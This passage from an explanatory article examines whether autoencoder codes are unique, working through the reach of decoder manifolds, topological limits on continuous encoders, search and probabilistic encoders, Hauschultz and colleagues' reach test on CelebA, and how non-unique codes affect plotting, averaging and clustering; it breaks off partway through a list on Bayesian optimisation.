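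The difference can be very large in a space with many dimensions. If the same parabola lies in the 12,288-dimensional space of small colour images, with all the extra coordinates equal to zero, there are 12,287 independent perpendicular directions at its bottom. Only upward movement leads to ties, and an observation reached from the bottom is tied only if its height exceeds ½. A randomly chosen perpendicular direction typically has an upward or downward component of about 1/√12,287, or 0.009. In a typical direction that slopes upward, one could therefore move about 55 units before meeting a tie, which is 110 times the pointwise normal reach. The errors of a real decoder need not point in random directions, and a real manifold bends in more than one direction. But the example shows how cautious the guarantee can be, which matters when most observations in a data set fall outside it.

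### Smoothness and self-crossings

An encoder usually returns a code whose output is close to the nearest point but not exactly on it. Evaluating r_N at the wrong point is fairly harmless if r_N changes gradually, and Hauschultz proves that it is continuous on any smooth closed manifold without edges. Continuity can fail on a surface that merely has no corners. The dissertation constructs such a surface from circular arcs of radius r, so that its tangents vary continuously but its curvature jumps. At one point of the surface r_N is 2r, while points arbitrarily close to it have values of about r.

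Neural networks can have the same defect. Hauschultz and colleagues use an activation function called ELU, whose second derivative jumps at zero in its standard form, so the continuity theorem does not strictly cover their decoders. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is worse because its slope jumps. A ReLU decoder's manifold consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Ties occur arbitrarily close to any crease, so a manifold with even one crease has zero reach. This agrees with Federer's result that the graph of a function with bounded slope has positive reach only if the slope changes at a bounded rate.

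Self-crossings also reduce the reach to zero. Suppose that two branches of a manifold cross at a right angle, like the horizontal and vertical axes of a chart. For the point x = (s, 0) on the horizontal branch and y = (0, t) on the vertical one,

R(x, y) = (s² + t²)/(2t)

which is smallest at t = s, where it equals s. The pointwise normal reach therefore shrinks to zero as x approaches the crossing. At the crossing itself, oddly, r_N is infinite. Both branches count as tangent there, so no other point has a perpendicular part. This is harmless but uninformative, since no other observation has the crossing as its nearest point.

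A program that uses the decoder's derivative at a single code treats only one of the two branches as tangent. It would then calculate R = t/2 for points on the other branch, and the infimum would be zero. Hauschultz proves that this happens whenever the derivative misses some of the tangent directions at a crossing, and that the calculated value is continuous there. So the calculation doesn't falsely guarantee a unique code at such a crossing.

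This can happen where two branches touch without crossing, like the edges of two coins lying side by side. The branches share a tangent line at the point of contact, so the derivative gives every tangent direction there. If both coins have radius 1, the calculated value is 1 at the point of contact, even though it falls to zero along either edge approaching that point. An observation on the straight line between one coin's centre and the point of contact has the point of contact as its only nearest point. But if the decoder traces the two edges with different codes, the point of contact has two codes, and so does the observation.

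### Reach as a condition on the data's manifold

In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) used reach to state the manifold hypothesis in a form that data could refute. An unrestricted manifold can fit any finite data set, so they considered only manifolds with a given dimension d, volume at most V and reach at least τ. The limit on volume stops the manifold from winding through the whole space, and the limit on reach prevents sharp bends and keeps separate parts from nearly touching. They thought a limit on reach was natural because one can denoise data that lie within the reach by moving each observation to the nearest point on the manifold.

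Their algorithm takes random samples from an unknown distribution inside a ball of radius 1, along with a target ε for the mean squared distance to the manifold. It then reports one of two conclusions:

- Some manifold with volume at most CV and reach at least τ/C has a mean squared distance of at most Cε from the data.
- No manifold with volume at most V/C and reach at least Cτ has a mean squared distance of at most ε/C.

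Here C is a constant that depends only on d. At least one of the statements must be true, and the algorithm reports a true one with probability at least 1 − δ, for any δ chosen in advance. Both can be true in borderline cases, and then either answer counts as correct. The number of samples needed is of the order of

n = (N ln⁴(N/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε², where N = V(1/τᵈ + 1/(ετ)^(d/2))

The number of dimensions of the observation space does not appear in the formula for N, so images with more pixels do not by themselves require more samples. The number of samples rises steeply as the reach shrinks. For a ten-dimensional manifold, halving τ multiplies the first term of N by 1,024 and the second by 32. Computing time rises even faster, because the number of arithmetic steps grows exponentially with nV/τᵈ. The result shows that a test is possible in principle, but the algorithm is far too slow for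 data such as photographs.

If the algorithm reports the first conclusion, Markov's inequality applied to the mean squared distance shows that at most a fraction C³ε/τ² of the observations lie farther from the manifold than its guaranteed reach of τ/C. If ε is small enough compared with τ², nearly all observations have a unique nearest point on that manifold. An autoencoder trained on the same data may have learned a different manifold with a much smaller reach, and the test provides no information about it.

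The later paper *Fitting a manifold of large reach to noisy data* (Fefferman, Ivanov and colleagues, 2019) constructs a manifold instead of only testing for one. Its algorithm takes noisy samples of a d-dimensional manifold with reach above τ. If the noise is small enough, the algorithm very probably produces a manifold that is close to the original and has reach above cτ/d⁶, where c is a fixed constant. Ordinary autoencoder training offers no such guarantee. But the guaranteed reach shrinks quickly as d grows, since d⁶ is already a million when d is 10.

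The amount of data required is another obstacle. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) calculates that the error bound for a related 2018 method shrinks roughly as (log n/n)^(1/d) with n samples, down to a floor set by noise. Halving the bound therefore requires at least 2ᵈ times as many samples, or about 67 million times as many for d = 26, the lowest estimate for ImageNet.

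## What an encoder can output where there are several best codes

When two distant codes are equally good for an observation, a small change in the observation can make the best code jump from one to the other. Most encoders are neural networks that compute continuous functions, so their codes can't jump. The alternatives are to search for the code separately for each observation or to output a probability distribution over codes.

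### Continuous encoders

For the parabola decoder f(z) = (z, z²), the best code is about −0.712 at the observation (−0.01, 1) and +0.712 at (0.01, 1). A continuous encoder that outputs the best code at both observations must also output every code in between, including 0, somewhere on the short segment joining them. The code 0 leaves an error of about 1 there, compared with about 0.86 for the best code.

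The extra error from an in-between code depends on the observation's height. For an observation (0, h) on the medial axis, the squared error of the code z exceeds the smallest possible by (z² − (h − ½))². At z = 0, midway between the two best codes, this excess is 0.25 at height 1 and 2.25 at height 2. At height 0.6, where the two best codes are closer together, it is only 0.01.

A steeper encoder confines the loss to fewer observations. Suppose that at height 1 the code rises steadily from −0.707 to +0.707 across a narrow strip centred on the axis. The squared error in the strip then averages about 0.13 above the minimum, almost regardless of the strip's width. Halving the width halves the share of observations affected, so a continuous encoder can bring the average error as close to the minimum as we like. But in a strip 0.02 wide, the code must change about 70 times as fast as the observation.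 Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, discourage functions this steep.

Training can also shift the strip to one side of the axis. If most of the data lie to the right of the axis, moving the strip to the left can lower the average error because it then affects fewer observations. Observations between the strip and the axis then get codes on the wrong arm of the parabola, but this adds little error close to the axis. For example, giving (−0.01, 1) the code +0.707 instead of −0.707 increases its squared error by only 0.028.

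Malthouse (1998), in *Limitations of nonlinear PCA as performed with generic neural networks*, studied Kramer's five-layer autoencoders, which fit a curve or surface to the training data. The first three layers form the encoder, which computes a continuous function. Malthouse showed that this continuity makes the networks' projections less accurate than they could be. It also prevents the networks from modelling curves or surfaces that cross themselves, or parameterising a curve in a way that jumps.

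For example, the looped curve f(z) = (z² − 1, z³ − z) crosses itself at (0, 0). Observations near the crossing need a code close to 1 if they lie on one branch and close to −1 if they lie on the other. A continuous encoder that outputs both codes must also output 0 for some observation very near the crossing. The code 0 decodes to (−1, 0), at the far end of the loop, so the error for that observation is about 1.

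Trained networks can nevertheless come close to jumping. In *Nonlinear principal component analysis of noisy data*, Hsieh (2007) trained autoencoders with a single-number code on 500 points from a parabola with heavy noise, 30 times for each of eight weight-penalty strengths. The run with the lowest error learned a zigzag instead of a parabola. A zigzag passes closer to more of the data, but neighbouring observations on either side of a tie get codes from distant parts of the zigzag. More data would not help, because a zigzag can have a lower error than the right curve even with unlimited samples.

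As a remedy, Hsieh paired each observation with its nearest neighbour and computed an inconsistency index, which is one minus the correlation between the two codes across all pairs. Choosing the run with the lowest product of error and inconsistency gave a curve much closer to the parabola. In another test, on an elongated cloud of points with no curved structure, the network with the lowest error had a mean squared error 63% below that of a straight line, but its inconsistency was 9.5 times as high.

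The code can jump abruptly without affecting the reconstructions. In *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), an autoencoder learned images of several balls. Its decoder adds up contributions from separate blocks of the code, and exchanging two blocks leaves the image unchanged. If two identical balls gradually swap places, the final image is the same as the first, but a code that followed each ball continuously would end with its blocks exchanged. The encoder always gives the same image the same code, so the code must jump at some point during the swap. In one test, a single ball moved steadily across the image, and the reconstructions matched it perfectly despite a jump in the code.

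### Data on closed curves and surfaces

Continuity can force errors even on data that lie exactly on a manifold, if the manifold's overall shape doesn't fit into the space of codes. Take data on a circle of radius 1 and an encoder that gives each observation one number. Let g(θ) be the code at angle θ, and compare it with the code of the opposite point:

h(θ) = g(θ) − g(θ + π)

Half a turn later, h has the same size but the opposite sign. A continuous function that changes sign passes through zero, so some pair of opposite points shares a code, and the decoder gives both the same reconstruction. The two points are 2 apart, so the reconstruction is at least 1 away from one of them. Every continuous autoencoder with a single code number therefore has a worst-case error of at least 1, which is no better than a decoder that always outputs the centre of the circle, exactly 1 away from every point.

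Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Autoencoding Dynamics*, prove two general limits for data on a smooth manifold:

- **Too few code numbers.** If the manifold has more dimensions than the code, every region of it, however small, has a positive worst-case error that no continuous encoder and decoder can go below. The proof places a small sphere inside the region. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which generalises the argument for the circle, some pair of opposite points on the sphere has the same code.
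- **As many code numbers as dimensions.** If the manifold is also bounded and has no edges, the worst-case error over the whole of it is at least its reach.

The reach here is that of the data's manifold, not the decoder's. For the circle, the second limit is again 1. If every error were below 1, the segment from an observation to its reconstruction could not touch the centre, so as the observation went once round the circle, the reconstruction would also go once round the centre. But the code moves along a line and can only return to its starting value by going back over the same numbers. The reconstruction would have to retrace its path and its turns would cancel out, so at least one error must be 1 or more.

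Under this second limit, the large errors can still be rare. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023), in *Why should autoencoders work?*, proved that networks can make the error as small as desired everywhere outside an arbitrarily small part of the manifold. That part can avoid every training observation, so even a near-zero training error doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere. For a circle, the encoder cuts the curve at one point and lays the rest out along a line. The later paper proves that reconstruction can be exact outside the small part. These proofs show that suitable functions exist, but Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) warn that training may not find them.

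Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, trained networks with hidden layers of 64 units to encode evenly spaced points on a circle as a single number each. Near one point of the circle, the squared error was about 1,000 times its typical value, and the reconstructions were scattered all over the circle. The location of this break depended on random initialisation and training, but when one part of the circle had few training points, the break fell there. Longer training shrank the break very slowly, and wider or deeper networks made little difference. Networks that encoded points on a sphere as two numbers each punctured the sphere at a point in much the same way.

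The break matters to people who use reconstruction error to find unusual data, as some particle physicists do. Batson and colleagues simulated collisions that produce three particles. These collisions form a five-dimensional manifold with the topology of a sphere. They trained an autoencoder with a five-number code on the collisions but omitted a narrow range of masses, where a new particle might appear. The network reconstructed the omitted collisions about as well as the rest, and the largest errors were at ordinary collisions near the break. A longer code reduced the errors but didn't make the omitted collisions stand out.

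### Codes that match the shape of the data

*Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) points out that an exact encoder for such data has to be discontinuous unless the space of codes has a suitable shape. The simplest way to provide a suitable shape is to add a number to the code. For example, one number can describe any short stretch of a circle, but encoding the whole circle continuously requires two, because a circle fits without a break into a plane but not into a line.

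Another way is to make the codes circular. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis*, by Scholz, Fraunholz and Selbig, uses a pair of units with values a and b. The network divides both values by √(a² + b²), so the pair always lies on a circle of radius 1. On data from a noisy circle, an ordinary autoencoder always left a gap in the curve, while the network with circular codes learned the whole closed curve.

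Circular codes remove the break on the data's circle, but several codes are still tied for best at its centre, where the best code can't vary continuously. In the network, the discontinuity occurs wherever a and b are both zero, because the division is undefined there.

*Constructing VAE Latent Spaces with Prescribed Topology* (2026) aims for the same kind of match for other shapes, in variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders output a distribution over codes. The method requires the shape of the data to be known in advance. An ordinary VAE sometimes learns part of the solution without this information, and may arrange its codes in a ring when the data vary periodically.

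A third approach is to give each observation many codes. The circle decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z) does this if its codes range over all real numbers. Kvalheim and Sontag use decoders of this kind to predict motion. They encode the starting position once, let the code change according to a rule and decode the result. A point that circles forever then has a code that grows forever, and the decoder gives the correct position at all times, even when the point passes the encoder's break. The encoder still fails on a small set of starting positions. Such decoders exist for circles and doughnut-shaped surfaces but not for spheres.

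### Searching for the code

A search for the best code can give neighbouring observations very different codes, because nothing requires it to keep them similar. A chapter by Scholz, Fraunholz and Selbig describes a network with a decoder but no encoder. During training, gradient descent adjusts each observation's code together with the decoder's weights. To encode a new observation, one holds the weights fixed and adjusts only the code until the error stops falling. In the chapter's test on noisy circular data, this decoder learned a curve that overlaps itself and covers the whole circle, which the ordinary autoencoder could not do.

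The result of such a search depends on where it starts. For the observation (0, 1) and the parabola decoder, gradient descent ends at +0.707 if it starts from a positive code and at −0.707 if it starts from a negative one. If it starts at exactly 0, it never moves because the slope there is zero, even though 0 has the largest reconstruction error of any code between −0.707 and +0.707.

The wrong starting point can do more harm away from the axis. For (0.2, 1), the best code is 0.79, with an error of 0.70. A search that starts from −1 stops at −0.57, where the error is 1.02 but every small change makes it worse. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero shows when this can happen. An observation (a, h) has two such stopping points if

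a² < (2/27)(2h − 1)³

with h above ½. At height 1, this includes every observation within 0.27 of the axis. The search can therefore end on the wrong arm at observations that are nowhere near a tie. One can start from several codes and keep the best result. Two starts are enough for the parabola, but with hundreds of code numbers there is usually no guarantee that any number of starts will find the best code.

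A trained encoder avoids the search by using one function for all observations. Researchers call this amortised inference because the effort of training the function is spread over every later use. The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. For an ordinary autoencoder with squared error, it is

gap(x) = ‖x − f(g(x))‖² − min over z of ‖x − f(z)‖²

At (0, 1), an encoder that outputs 0 has a gap of 0.25, while one that outputs either best code has none. The gap can also be large at observations with a single best code, because a network of limited size may approximate the best encoder poorly there. Sparse autoencoders have a similar gap.

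*Iterative Amortized Hierarchical VAE* (Penninga and van Sloun, 2026) measures how much of the error a search can remove. Its model has 30 layers of codes for small photographs and 40 for MRI scans. The paper uses the same trained weights to compare the encoder alone, a search alone, and a search that starts from the encoder's output.

| Method | Search steps | Error, photographs | Time (s) | Error, MRI scans | Time (s) |
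|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0 | 18.27 | 0.051 | 161.2 | 0.081 |
| Search alone | 5 | 29.10 | 0.068 | 228.5 | 0.093 |
| Search alone | 50 | 18.01 | 0.193 | 150.5 | 0.266 |
| Encoder, then search | 25 | 17.86 | 0.156 | 148.2 | 0.192 |
| Encoder, then search | 50 | 17.84 | 0.241 | 145.0 | 0.293 |

The errors are mean squared errors, so they are comparable only within each kind of image. Fifty search steps starting from the encoder's output reduced the error by 2% on the photographs and 10% on the scans, and took about four times as long as the encoder alone. The search alone did worse than the encoder until it had run for many steps. Penninga and van Sloun also reduced the computation in each step by having separate groups of code layers produce separate bands of detail in the image. Each step then needs only part of the decoder, which made the search about 35 times faster in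 deep networks.

Starting gradient descent from the encoder's output is efficient, but it helps little when several codes are about equally good. If the encoder gives an observation near the parabola's axis a code on the wrong arm, gradient descent will usually improve the code without moving it to the other arm. The combined method can therefore reduce the average error and still return one of several good codes with no sign that the others exist.

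### Distributions over codes

A probabilistic encoder can avoid the choice between jumping and compromising, because a distribution over codes can change gradually even where the best code jumps. The ideal distribution is the posterior, which gives the probability of each code once the observation is known. It depends on the prior, which is the distribution of codes before any observation, and on the amount of noise in the data. With a flat prior, which favours no code over another, and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the posterior is proportional to

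exp(−‖x − f(z)‖² / (2σ²))

For the parabola and the observation (0, 1), the squared error is 0.75 at the two best codes and 1 at the code 0. With σ = 0.2, the posterior is exp(0.25/0.08), or about 23, times as high at its two peaks as at 0. At (0.01, 1), the right-hand peak is about 1.4 times as high as the left-hand one, and at (0.1, 1) it is about 34 times as high. So under the posterior, (0.01, 1) has two plausible codes and (0.1, 1) has only one.

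Most VAEs can't represent this because their encoders output only a mean and a variance for each code number. These describe a single Gaussian, which has one peak. A Gaussian with the same mean as the posterior at (0, 1) peaks at 0, where the posterior is low. The usual training criterion strongly penalises putting probability where the posterior has little, so the best Gaussian by that criterion sits on one of the two peaks, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. It describes one fairly precise code and omits the other. The network that outputs the mean is also continuous, so the mean can't jump between the peaks as the observation crosses the axis.

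Premkumar and Lucioni (2026), in *The Diffusion Encoder*, separate two sources of error in such encoders. The approximation gap is the error that remains even with the best Gaussian for each observation, and the amortisation gap is the further error from computing all the Gaussians with one network. They cite two earlier studies which found that the amortisation gap is often larger. A more flexible distribution therefore addresses only the approximation gap, which may be the smaller of the two.

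They also show that a Gaussian encoder can distort the decoder. In their example, an observation is a single number x, equal to z² plus noise. Positive observations well above the noise have two plausible codes, near √x and −√x. They trained a Gaussian encoder with a decoder that could represent any cubic polynomial, including z². The decoder became mostly linear instead, because a linear decoder has a Gaussian posterior, which the encoder can match. This largely removed the ambiguity but made the decoder a worse model of the data.

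Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample through many small steps, can represent distributions with several peaks. Premkumar and Lucioni use one as the encoder, in a loop that alternates between two updates:

1. The diffusion model proposes codes for a batch of observations. Ten steps of gradient descent with added noise, known as Langevin steps, then move these codes towards the posterior for the current decoder, and the diffusion model learns to produce the improved codes.
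2. The decoder learns to reconstruct the observations from the same codes.

Using random sampling to improve an encoder's guesses is an older idea. In 2017, Hoffman proposed a version based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples from a distribution through a sequence of random moves.

The diffusion encoder trained stably on four image datasets, but an ordinary Gaussian VAE achieved slightly lower reconstruction error for the same amount of information in the code. In the z² example, the diffusion encoder's distributions were nearly symmetric around zero, as they should be, but still roughly Gaussian, even though the model could represent two peaks. Premkumar and Lucioni wonder whether Gaussian encoders are favoured for some general reason, but note that the diffusion model may have learned its target imperfectly. Training on a single H200, a high-end AI processor,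 took about 15 minutes for handwritten digits and nearly five and a half hours for 64-by-64-pixel photographs. The Langevin steps were the main bottleneck because they have to run one after another.

Small random steps also have trouble moving between separate peaks. In the parabola example, the code must cross a region where the posterior is 23 times lower than at the peaks. If the noise in the data is half as large, with σ = 0.1, that factor rises to about 270,000, and a short sequence of small steps will almost never cross. The samples may then all come from the peak where the search began, even though the posterior has two.

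### Sets of codes

An encoder could also return a set of codes without assigning probabilities to them. For the parabola and the observation (0, 1), it would return both −0.707 and +0.707.

An encoder should also output a set of codes when an incomplete observation fits several codes equally well. Scholz and colleagues give the example of a helix that makes one full turn, with one of the three coordinates missing from each observation. The other two coordinates usually determine the position on the curve. But one end of the helix lies directly above the other, so an observation there without its height fits both ends equally well, and they describe the two solutions as equally valid.

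With complete observations, a set of exactly best codes would rarely be useful, because observations with exact ties occupy no volume and almost every set would contain only one code. The set has to include codes that are nearly as good, and someone has to decide how near is enough. If the error may exceed the minimum by 5%, the observation (0.01, 1) has two ranges of acceptable codes, from −0.84 to −0.52 and from 0.48 to 0.88. Finding the whole set also requires a search over all codes, which is easy when a code is one number and impractical when it is hundreds. Most tools that use codes, such as scatter plots and standard clustering methods, take a single point for each observation, so they can't directly use the two ranges for (0.01, 1).

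## Testing trained autoencoders for unique codes

Hauschultz and colleagues devised a test of whether an observation can safely have just one code. An observation passes if its reconstruction error is smaller than the pointwise normal reach at its reconstruction f(z). This reach is how far one can move from f(z), perpendicular to the manifold, before another point of the manifold may become equally close.

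The reconstruction error is easy to compute. The pointwise normal reach is the smallest value of R(f(z), y) over all other points y of the decoder manifold. No program can check every point, so the test has to estimate the reach.

### Estimating the reach at a reconstruction

To compute R for a given y, one needs the part of y − f(z) that is perpendicular to the manifold. The decoder's Jacobian J at the code z makes this possible. J is a matrix with D rows and d columns, and each column gives the rates at which the D output numbers change as one code number changes. The columns therefore point along the manifold. If no column is a combination of the others, the matrix

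P = I − J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

removes the part of a vector that lies along the manifold and keeps the perpendicular part. This gives

R(f(z), y) = ‖y − f(z)‖² / (2‖P(y − f(z))‖)

The cheapest points to try as y are the reconstructions of the training data. But Hauschultz and colleagues note that these rarely cover the manifold densely when the data have many dimensions. They therefore run a separate search around each reconstruction:

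1. Draw a batch of points uniformly from a ball in the observation space, centred on f(z).
2. Pass each point through the encoder and then the decoder. The outputs lie on the decoder manifold.
3. Compute R for each output, and keep the smallest value found so far in any batch.
4. Set the ball's radius to twice that value and draw the next batch.

The estimate is the smallest value left after a fixed number of batches.

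Step 4 never excludes a point that could lower the estimate. The perpendicular part of a vector can't be longer than the vector itself, so the denominator of R(f(z), y) is at most 2‖y − f(z)‖, and R(f(z), y) is at least ½‖y − f(z)‖. Once the search has found a value r, no point more than 2r from f(z) can improve on it. Someone who only wants to know whether an observation passes can likewise start with a radius of twice its reconstruction error, because no point outside that ball could make the observation fail.

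For the parabola decoder f(z) = (z, z²), the pointwise normal reach at the reconstruction (1, 1) is 1.118. If the first batch produces the outputs with codes 0 and 2, their values of R are 2.236 and 11.18, so the estimate is 2.236 and the next ball has radius 4.472. If the second batch includes code −0.5, the estimate falls to 1.398, and if the third includes −0.9, it falls to 1.129. The exact minimum is at code −1, whose output is 2 away from (1, 1) and still inside the latest ball, which has radius 2.258.

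### Why sampling can only overestimate the reach

The smallest value over some points of the manifold can't be lower than the smallest value over all of them. Aamari and colleagues proved the same for the global reach, showing that an estimate from a finite sample is never too low and that adding points never raises it. This holds even with a poor encoder, because the decoder's outputs lie on the manifold whatever codes it receives. The one exception is rounding error, which can make the estimate too low when y is extremely close to f(z), because the formula then divides one tiny number by another.

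So an observation that fails with the estimate would also fail with the exact value, but one that passes with the estimate might fail with the exact value. For example, moving 1.2 from (1, 1) on the parabola along the inward perpendicular gives an observation at about (−0.07, 1.54). If the search stops at 1.398, this observation passes. But it is past the vertical axis, and the nearest point on the parabola is on the other arm, only 1.07 away.

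The overestimate could be large for images. Nearly all the volume of a ball in 12,288 dimensions is close to its surface, and a random direction in that space is almost perpendicular to a 128-dimensional manifold. If the autoencoder sends each sample roughly to the nearest point on the manifold, and the manifold is nearly flat at this scale, the outputs land only about a tenth of the ball's radius from f(z), since √(128/12,288) is 0.102. A search like this would detect how the manifold bends near the reconstruction but could easily miss a distant part that folds back towards it.

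### Noisy points on an arc

In their first experiment, Hauschultz and colleagues generated about 400 points in the plane along a circular arc. They added Gaussian noise that was strongest at the bottom of the arc and faded to zero a quarter-turn to either side. They then trained an autoencoder whose code was a single number, with three hidden layers of 128 units.

The decoder's curve bent to follow the noise, much like the zigzag in Hsieh's experiment, and the estimated reach was small at these bends. Some of the 400 points were farther from the curve than the pointwise normal reach. Hauschultz and colleagues wrote that this was "not a problem" for some of them, because they still had a unique nearest point. Others were equally close to different parts of the curve, so their codes could not be trusted. "Equally close" presumably means almost equally close, because exact ties occupy no area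 in the plane. Hauschultz and colleagues judged this from a plot and did not count either group.

### Celebrity faces

The second experiment used CelebA, about 200,000 colour photographs of celebrities' faces, at 64 by 64 pixels. The encoder had seven convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. Six of them halved the height and width of the image, reducing it to a single position whose 128 numbers formed the code. The decoder mirrored this structure. Training took one million updates on batches of 128 images, enough to show the network each photograph more than 600 times.

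Hauschultz and colleagues then estimated the pointwise normal reach for the held-out validation images and plotted it against the reconstruction error. Almost all the images fell outside the reach, but the paper gives no exact percentage.

They also found that the estimate levelled off after a few batches, and that starting radii of 1.0 and 0.01 led to about the same values after 100 batches. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they may seem, because a running minimum also levels off when the search keeps missing the same parts of the manifold. From the second batch onwards, both searches set their radius by the same rule, so if one kept missing part of the manifold, the other would too.

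Hauschultz and colleagues did not prove how fast their estimate converges. According to *Optimal Reach Estimation and Metric Learning* (2022), the error of Aamari and colleagues' estimator of the global reach shrinks as n^(−1/d) with n samples if a bottleneck sets the reach, and more slowly if curvature does. For d = 128, halving the error requires 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) times as many samples, even at the faster rate. Estimating the reach at a single point may be easier, since the samples needn't cover the whole manifold.

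None of this changes the main result for CelebA. If the estimates are too high, the exact values are lower, and the images that failed would fail by a larger margin.

### False alarms and false passes

Even with an exact value for the reach, the test can be wrong in both directions. The parabola has examples of each.

| Observation | Encoder's code | Error | Pointwise normal reach | Result | Best codes |
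|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Pass | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Fail | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0.866 | Fail | ±0.707 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.118 | Pass | ±0.707 |

The observation (0, −1) is a false alarm because it lies below the parabola, and ties occur only above it.

The last row is a false pass caused by the encoder's inaccuracy. The theorem behind the pointwise normal reach applies only to observations that lie on a perpendicular to the manifold at their reconstruction. The line from (1, 1) to (0, 1) is horizontal and the parabola has slope 2 at (1, 1), so they aren't perpendicular and the theorem doesn't apply.

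Hauschultz and colleagues state their guarantee with Federer's local reach, not the pointwise normal reach. The local reach works even if the encoder misses the nearest point. At (1, 1) it is 1, no larger than the error of (0, 1), so (0, 1) correctly gets no guarantee. But the local reach is hard to compute. The pointwise normal reach is never smaller, so an observation outside it is also outside the local reach. The pointwise normal reach can therefore flag observations that lack the guarantee, but it can't certify the rest.

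Improving the code before the test could avoid this kind of false pass. Gradient descent on the code, starting from 1, ends at 0.707, where the error is perpendicular to the curve. The test then gives the correct result, shown in the third row.

False alarms are harder to avoid, and they are probably much more common in high dimensions. At each reconstruction, the CelebA manifold has 12,288 − 128 = 12,160 independent perpendicular directions, and the test uses the distance that is safe in the worst of them. The manifold's bending at a point depends on the decoder's second derivatives. There is one for each pair of code numbers, counting each number paired with itself, so the manifold can bend in at most 128 × 129/2 = 8,256 independent directions. At least 3,904 of the perpendicular directions therefore involve no bending at that point. An error in those directions can lead to a tie with some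 other part of the manifold, but not because of a sharp bend at the reconstruction.

For a particular observation x, only the direction of its own error matters, and a test restricted to that direction would avoid false alarms caused by the others. But this would amount to checking whether another point of the manifold is at least as close to x as f(z) is, so one may as well search directly for another code that reconstructs x at least as well. Finding one far from z would show that x's code is not unique, whereas failing the reach test shows only that uniqueness is not guaranteed. Finding none would prove little, because a search over codes of 128 numbers could miss one. Hauschultz and colleagues reported no such search for the CelebA images.

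### What a failure means

Hauschultz and colleagues describe the CelebA result in two incompatible ways. In the text, they conclude that "we cannot guarantee a unique representation" and call this a warning sign. In the caption of the plot, they write that an image on the failing side of the line "does not have a unique encoder". The caption was already in the paper's first version, from June 2022, and Hauschultz kept it in the dissertation.

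Only the statement in the text follows from the theorem. The observation (0, −1) is a counterexample to the caption, since it fails the test but has one best code. The caption is also very implausible for CelebA. The set of tied observations has zero volume, so the decoder would have to be placed in an extraordinary way for almost every new photograph to be exactly tied.

In the dissertation's summary, as in its text, a data point that fails the test is "not ensured" to have a unique best code. Hauschultz remarks that most points beyond the global reach still have a unique nearest point, and the volume-zero theorem implies the same for points beyond the pointwise normal reach.

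The test doesn't measure how often a very different code reconstructs an image almost as well as the best code. An image can fail for this reason or because the manifold bends sharply in a direction unrelated to the image's reconstruction error, and the CelebA plot doesn't distinguish the two. The share of faces with such an alternative code could be close to zero or close to one, and nobody has estimated it.

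### Later measurements of reach

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on a larger or newer model. The evidence comes from three small autoencoders. Hauschultz and colleagues trained the third on handwritten digits to try a remedy. The dissertation reports that most data points failed the test in all three.

Memory and computing time may be one reason. Hauschultz and colleagues published their source code but warned that the Jacobian can use a lot of memory and that the estimator is slow. For the CelebA model, the Jacobian has about 1.6 million entries. For a decoder that turns 16,384 code numbers into a 512-by-512 colour image, it would have nearly 13 billion, or about 52 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Iterative methods could avoid storing the whole matrix, but they would need many passes through the decoder for each sample.

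The closest later work is *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, which tracks reach through the layers of a β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder. The images come from two collections in which only a few known properties vary, such as object size and orientation, so the paper can cover each data manifold with a dense grid, estimate tangents from neighbouring grid points and then minimise R over pairs of points. Reach fell and curvature rose in deeper layers, which the paper interprets as the manifolds becoming more intricate and coming closer to crossing themselves.

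This result suggests that networks can make a well-behaved manifold harder to project onto. But the paper does not compare the reach with reconstruction errors, so it doesn't show how many images would pass Hauschultz and colleagues' test. The method also works only for manifolds of up to four or five dimensions. A grid with ten values per dimension needs 10,000 points in four dimensions and 10¹²⁸ points in 128 dimensions.

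Theoretical work usually assumes a favourable reach instead of measuring it. Yan and colleagues, for instance, derive their error bound for denoising autoencoders by assuming that the typical noise size is below a fixed fraction of the reach of the clean data's manifold, not the decoder's.

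## Whether non-unique codes make a representation untrustworthy

Where an observation has several best codes, the encoder picks one of them arbitrarily. Hauschultz and colleagues argue that any analysis of the codes can then mislead, because it lacks the information that another code would have been just as good. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People treat an observation's code as a fact about the observation.
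2. Some observations have other codes that are equally good, or nearly so.
3. The encoder outputs one of these codes and gives no sign that the others exist.
4. Therefore, any conclusion that would change with another of these codes is unsupported.

An unsupported conclusion can still be true, because the encoder may happen to output the code that best reflects how the observation arose. But no one can tell from the code whether it did.

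### What people do with codes

The simplest use of a representation is a scatter plot with one dot per observation, such as biologists make of proteins and chemists make of molecules. If a protein has two good codes that are far apart, its dot could just as well be on the other side of the plot, where it would seem related to different proteins.

Many people also average codes, which can produce a code that fits the observations worse than the original codes do. Take the parabola decoder f(z) = (z, z²) and two almost identical observations, one just to the right of (0, 1) and one just to the left. Their best codes are about +0.707 and −0.707, and either code reconstructs either observation with an error of about 0.866. The average of the two codes is 0, which decodes to (0, 0), at a distance of about 1 from both observations. If the encoder had put both observations on the right arm, the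 average would have been about 0.707 and the error would have stayed at about 0.866.

Averaging the same two codes can also be reasonable. If the observations are at (0.707, 0.5) and (−0.707, 0.5), the code 0 is the midpoint between them along the curve. Someone who sees only the codes can't tell these cases apart.

Clustering depends on averages too. The k-means method assigns each code to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats. It could easily put the two observations near (0, 1) in different clusters. Hauschultz and colleagues cite a 2022 project by Hadipour and colleagues that clustered small molecules this way, using codes from a variational autoencoder.

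Their last example is Bayesian optimisation, a way of searching for something with a desirable property when each test is expensive. Stanton and colleagues used it in 2022 to design biological sequences. Over a latent space, the search repeats four steps:

1. Encode everything tested so far.
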